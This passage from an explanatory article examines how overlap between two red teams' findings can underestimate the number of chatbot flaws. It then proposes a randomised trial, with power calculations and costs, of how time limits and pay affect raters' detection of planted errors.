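The overall estimate is about 80 flaws, but there are 120. A reader would think the teams had missed 18 flaws when they had missed 58, most of them hard. Separate estimates for easy and hard flaws would be right in principle, as the bottom row shows, but there is a 55% chance that the teams find no hard flaws in common, in which case the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

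Shared working conditions make the problem worse. If both teams have to abandon every conversation after 20 minutes, and the hard flaws take longer to appear, neither team finds any of them. The overlap among easy flaws then gives an estimate of 60, and the report looks almost complete. Hiring two vendors does little to prevent this if the developer gives both the same brief, time limit and list of harms.

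Other instructions can raise the estimate. If a manager tells the second team to avoid attacks the first has already tried, the overlap shrinks and the estimate grows. Strict matching also raises the estimate. In the example above, a reviewer who treats half of the 22 shared finds as different flaws would raise it from 80 to about 160.

The estimate is most useful when the teams work independently under deliberately different conditions, such as one team working short sessions paid per finding and the other working long sessions paid by the hour. Someone who doesn't know which team wrote which report should then match the findings. If flaws that are hard for one team to find still tend to be hard for the other, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

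### A trial of the conditions themselves

All these checks are meant to detect problems after the work is done. A randomised trial could directly measure how strongly time and pay affect what raters find, and it wouldn't have to be large.

Each rater would judge 40 chatbot answers in a random order. Experts would have planted one factual error in each of ten answers and checked that the other 30 were sound. A computer would randomly assign each rater to a limit of five or 15 minutes per answer, and separately to hourly pay or a fixed price per answer, making four groups. The fixed price should equal $20 an hour for someone who uses all the time allowed, so that the two kinds of pay reward different things but are equally generous.

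The main outcome would be the share of planted errors that raters report. The organisers should also count false alarms among the sound answers, since a rater who flags everything would catch every error. They would use logs of time spent and sources opened to judge how thoroughly raters searched. To separate errors that raters missed from errors they noticed but didn't report, the organisers could ask each rater at the end to list any doubts they had left out, with no effect on pay.

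Suppose the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of errors found. With independent judgements, the number each side of the comparison needs is

7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353.

But each rater judges ten planted errors, and careful people will do better on all of them. If the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and each group needs about 990 judgements, or 99 raters. Half the raters get each timer and half get each form of pay, so the same 200 people are enough to test both. Detecting a rise of only five points would take nearly 800 people, as would finding out whether extra time helps ten points more under hourly pay than under a fixed price.

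If a fifth of raters drop out, the organisers should recruit 250. Even if everyone stayed and used all their time, wages at $20 an hour would come to about $33,000, roughly half of what Anthropic paid crowd workers for the 2022 dataset. Paying experts to plant and check the errors would add to this. The organisers should record each person's group before the first task, because if hurried raters quit more often, the ones who remain may be unusually capable.

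This design doesn't measure how pay affects who applies. To measure that too, the organisers could advertise the job at two rates and, after hiring, raise some of the lower-paid raters to the higher rate. Comparing these raters with people who applied at the higher rate would show whether better pay attracts better raters. Comparing them with colleagues still on the lower rate would show whether better pay makes the same kind of rater more careful.

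A vendor may be able to change the timer only for whole teams. With teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates' scores, the trial would need almost twice as many people, or about ten teams on each side. Researchers could run a similar trial for red teamers by planting known weaknesses in a test model, half that appear within a few messages and half that appear only in long conversations. This trial would probably need more people, because testers differ widely in skill and each would have time to find only a few flaws.
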